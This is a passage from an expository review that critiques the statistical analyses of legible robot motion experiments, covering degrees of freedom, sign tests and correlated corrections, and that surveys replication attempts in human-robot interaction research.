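Dragan and colleagues found that legible motion did not significantly shorten total task time (p = .27), but this result may come from how they analyzed their data. They describe their analysis as a repeated-measures test, which accounts for the same people trying all three motions by removing differences in their general speed before comparing the motions.

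The reported statistics, F(2, 51) = 52.06 for coordination time and F(2, 51) = 32.59 for total task time, don't fit that description. The second number in the brackets is the error degrees of freedom, the amount of independent information left for estimating random variation. For 18 people in three conditions, a standard repeated-measures test has (18 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 34. An ordinary test that treats the 54 times as coming from 54 different people has 54 − 3 = 51.

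The paper also reports that motion type explained 67 percent of the variation in coordination time and 56 percent of the variation in total task time. These are exactly the values the ordinary test would give, so the analysis seems to have counted differences between people as random variation, which would make a real benefit harder to detect.

The paper's own counts allow a simple check. Fifteen of the 18 participants had a shorter total task time with legible motion than with predictable motion. If the motion made no difference, each person would be equally likely to be faster with either, as in a coin toss. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3:

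p = 2 × (816 + 153 + 18 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁸ = .008

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways in which 15, 16, 17 or all 18 people could have been faster. Multiplying the result by three, to allow for the three possible comparisons between motions, gives .023, still below .05.

This sign test is not in the paper. It counts how many people were faster but ignores by how much, so three people who lost a lot of time could cancel out 15 small savings. Choosing a new test after seeing the results also makes a significant finding less convincing. Each person contributed only one ambiguous order per motion.

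A rough reconstruction of the paired test gives a p-value of about .14 if people's times with the two motions were uncorrelated, about .04 if they correlated at .5, and about .01 if they correlated at .7. Only the original times can show which correlation is right, and without them, p = .27 is poor evidence that legible motion saved people no time.

The coordination-time result is stronger under a sign test. Seventeen of the 18 participants inferred the goal sooner with legible motion, which gives a p-value of about .0001, compared with the reported .01.

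### Counting corrections instead of people

The correction study's analysis of when people intervened makes some results look more certain than they are. The study reports F(2, 1944) for these tests. With six groups, that means it treated about 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people.

Someone who likes to wait will tend to correct the robot late every time, so their thirtieth correction adds little to what the first few showed. And because each person saw only one type of motion, a few unusually patient people in one group could make it look as if the robot's motion had caused the waiting.

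A standard formula estimates how many independent corrections the data are worth:

Effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of corrections, m is the average number per person (about 32.5), and ρ is the correlation between corrections by the same person. The 1,950 corrections carry as much information as about 470 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and about 190 if ρ is 0.3.

The study used three measures of when people stepped in: the time, the share of the path left, and how far the goal suggested by the robot's motion was from the correct one. On each measure, it found that the effect of the robot's reliability depended on the type of motion, including illegible motion. A rough adjustment is to reduce each F value by the same factor as the number of corrections and compare the result with the threshold for 60 people.

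| Measure | Reported F | Correlation at which it stops being significant |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between suggested and correct goal | 4.82 | 0.02 |
| Time of first correction | 23.39 | 0.20 |
| Share of the path left | 34.74 | 0.32 |

The first result would not hold if each person's corrections were even slightly correlated. The other two could hold under a moderate correlation. This adjustment is only approximate, because people supervising the unreliable robot made many more corrections than the others. A model that accounts for each person's habits would test the results properly. The researchers acknowledge that treating the corrections as independent may have inflated the degrees of freedom.

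They avoided the problem in their analysis of missed and unnecessary corrections by calculating one rate per person. Those tests have 54 error degrees of freedom, which is correct for 60 people in six groups.

Overcounting makes significant results easier to get, so it can't explain why the study failed to find earlier corrections with legible motion. The differences between legible and predictable motion were small and not all in the same direction. When the reliable robot moved legibly, for example, people first corrected it slightly later in seconds but with slightly more of the path left.

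### The choice of baseline

The measured benefit of legible motion also depends on the motion it is compared with. Dragan and colleagues deliberately used the least legible of several functional paths for the tea orders, so the 67 percent of variation explained by motion type mostly reflects how hard that path was to read. The figure therefore doesn't measure the benefit of legible motion over an efficient path.

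Giving direct and legible motions the same duration also favors legible motion, because it leaves out the extra time the longer path would take. Suppose a direct reach takes 6 seconds and people infer the goal after 3. If a legible reach of the same duration lets them infer it after 2, they save 1 second. But if the legible path is 14 percent longer and the robot can't speed up, the reach takes 6.84 seconds and people infer the goal after 2.28. They then save only 0.72 seconds, and the robot arrives 0.84 seconds later than it would with the direct reach.

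Equal durations are still sensible for testing whether the shape of a path conveys the goal. To test whether legible motion is worth using, researchers also need to compare the motions at the same speed limit. *Legible Shared Autonomy* did this, so it could detect the 12 percent increase in time. In Chang and colleagues' study, the robot's full sequence took 60.5 seconds with legible motion and 62.0 seconds with predictable motion, so the legible robot had, if anything, a slight time advantage.

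The baseline that best isolates the effect of legibility is the same planner with its legibility term switched off. Amirian and colleagues used this baseline when they showed 132 people videos of their simulated robot waiter from two observers' viewpoints. The hallway studies also used it, but the researchers tuned each controller separately until it behaved as intended, so some of the difference between two hallway controllers may come from how strongly each was tuned to signal rather than from what it signaled.

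### Replications of legible-motion experiments

A direct replication repeats a study as closely as possible with new people. If it fails, the original result may have been due to chance. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different task, robot or measure, so a failure may mean that the claim is wrong or that it doesn't apply to the new situation.

Chang and colleagues' study comes closest to a conceptual replication of the tea-order experiment. It used Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, many of the same questionnaire items and the same number of participants, but a different robot task. The results seem to contradict each other. Legible motion significantly improved timing but not ratings in the tea-order experiment, while in the cup-emptying task it significantly improved ratings but not timing.

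That pattern could arise by chance. If the true effect on each measure were 0.5, each study would have about an even chance of detecting it, so two such studies would disagree about significance about half the time even if the tasks made no difference. The different tasks may well have had an effect, but two studies of 18 people are too small to show it.

The second hallway study comes closer to a direct replication. It used the same robot, hallway and task with 45 new people, but added distraction. People's acceleration was a planned measure in both studies, and social momentum's advantage over functional motion was significant both times.

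Conflict-resolution time also gave the same ranking in both studies, but this is weaker confirmation. Goyal and colleagues introduced the measure in their full paper, after they had presented questionnaire results from both studies in a short conference report. The second study was therefore not a test of a measure they had chosen in advance.

### Replication in human-robot interaction research

Small samples are common throughout the field. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann and colleagues (2022) reviewed nine meta-analyses. The median number of participants was 37 in experiments on personal space, 29 in those on children's trust in robots and 22 in those on robot design for work. Most effects were small to moderate. Several of the meta-analyses had to leave out studies that didn't report averages, standard deviations or other basic statistics.

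Testing many outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. Leichtmann and colleagues point out that five independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one. With the 12 planned outcomes in the first hallway study, the chance would be 46 percent. But seven of the 12 showed a significant difference between at least two controllers. Chance alone would rarely produce that many, although it is more likely to do so when outcomes are related and each allows several comparisons, as they did here.

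Few researchers have tried to replicate experiments with robots. Leichtmann and colleagues describe a 2021 project in which Ullman and colleagues repeated one of their own studies because they doubted its result. The original study had 42 participants. A direct replication had 200, a conceptual replication with a different robot had 140, and an online version had 396. All three failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the team concluded that the first study's main finding had been a false positive.

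Two other conceptual replications in the review also failed. One, with 107 participants, tested whether people give a humanoid robot more flattering answers, as they had given a computer in earlier research. The other replaced a physical robot with a virtual one, but with only 38 participants it could easily have missed a real effect.

In *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot* (Strait, Lier and colleagues, 2020), teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico tested whether a reaction-time effect that psychologists had found when two people share a task also occurs when one partner is a robot. According to Leichtmann and colleagues, the effect replicated. A second hypothesis, about how people perceived the robot, remained unresolved because two of the three sites lost data.

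These replication attempts show that a significant result from about 40 people can disappear in a larger study, even when the original team runs it. There are too few attempts to estimate what share of the field's findings would replicate, and none of them involved legible motion.

According to Gunes, Broz and colleagues (2022) in *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction*, a major conference introduced a theme for reproductions of earlier work in 2020. But *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) explains that researchers still have little incentive to repeat studies, because journals and conferences prefer new and significant findings. A workshop description, IEEE RO-MAN's *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), says the size of the replication problem is unknown. A follow-up workshop,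 IEEE RO-MAN's *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), proposed a project called Many Robots, in which several laboratories would repeat the same experiments. In 2025, its organizers were still deciding which studies to repeat.

The first hallway study would be practical to replicate. Its code is public, its robot is a commercial model, and a new team could name conflict-resolution time as the main measure before collecting any data. If the effect is as large as originally estimated, a replication would need few participants to confirm it.

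If the true effect on the time to choose a bin is 0.42, a replication of the cup-emptying study would need 47 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the original estimate was too high and the true effect is 0.3, the replication would need about 90, five times as many as took part in 2018.
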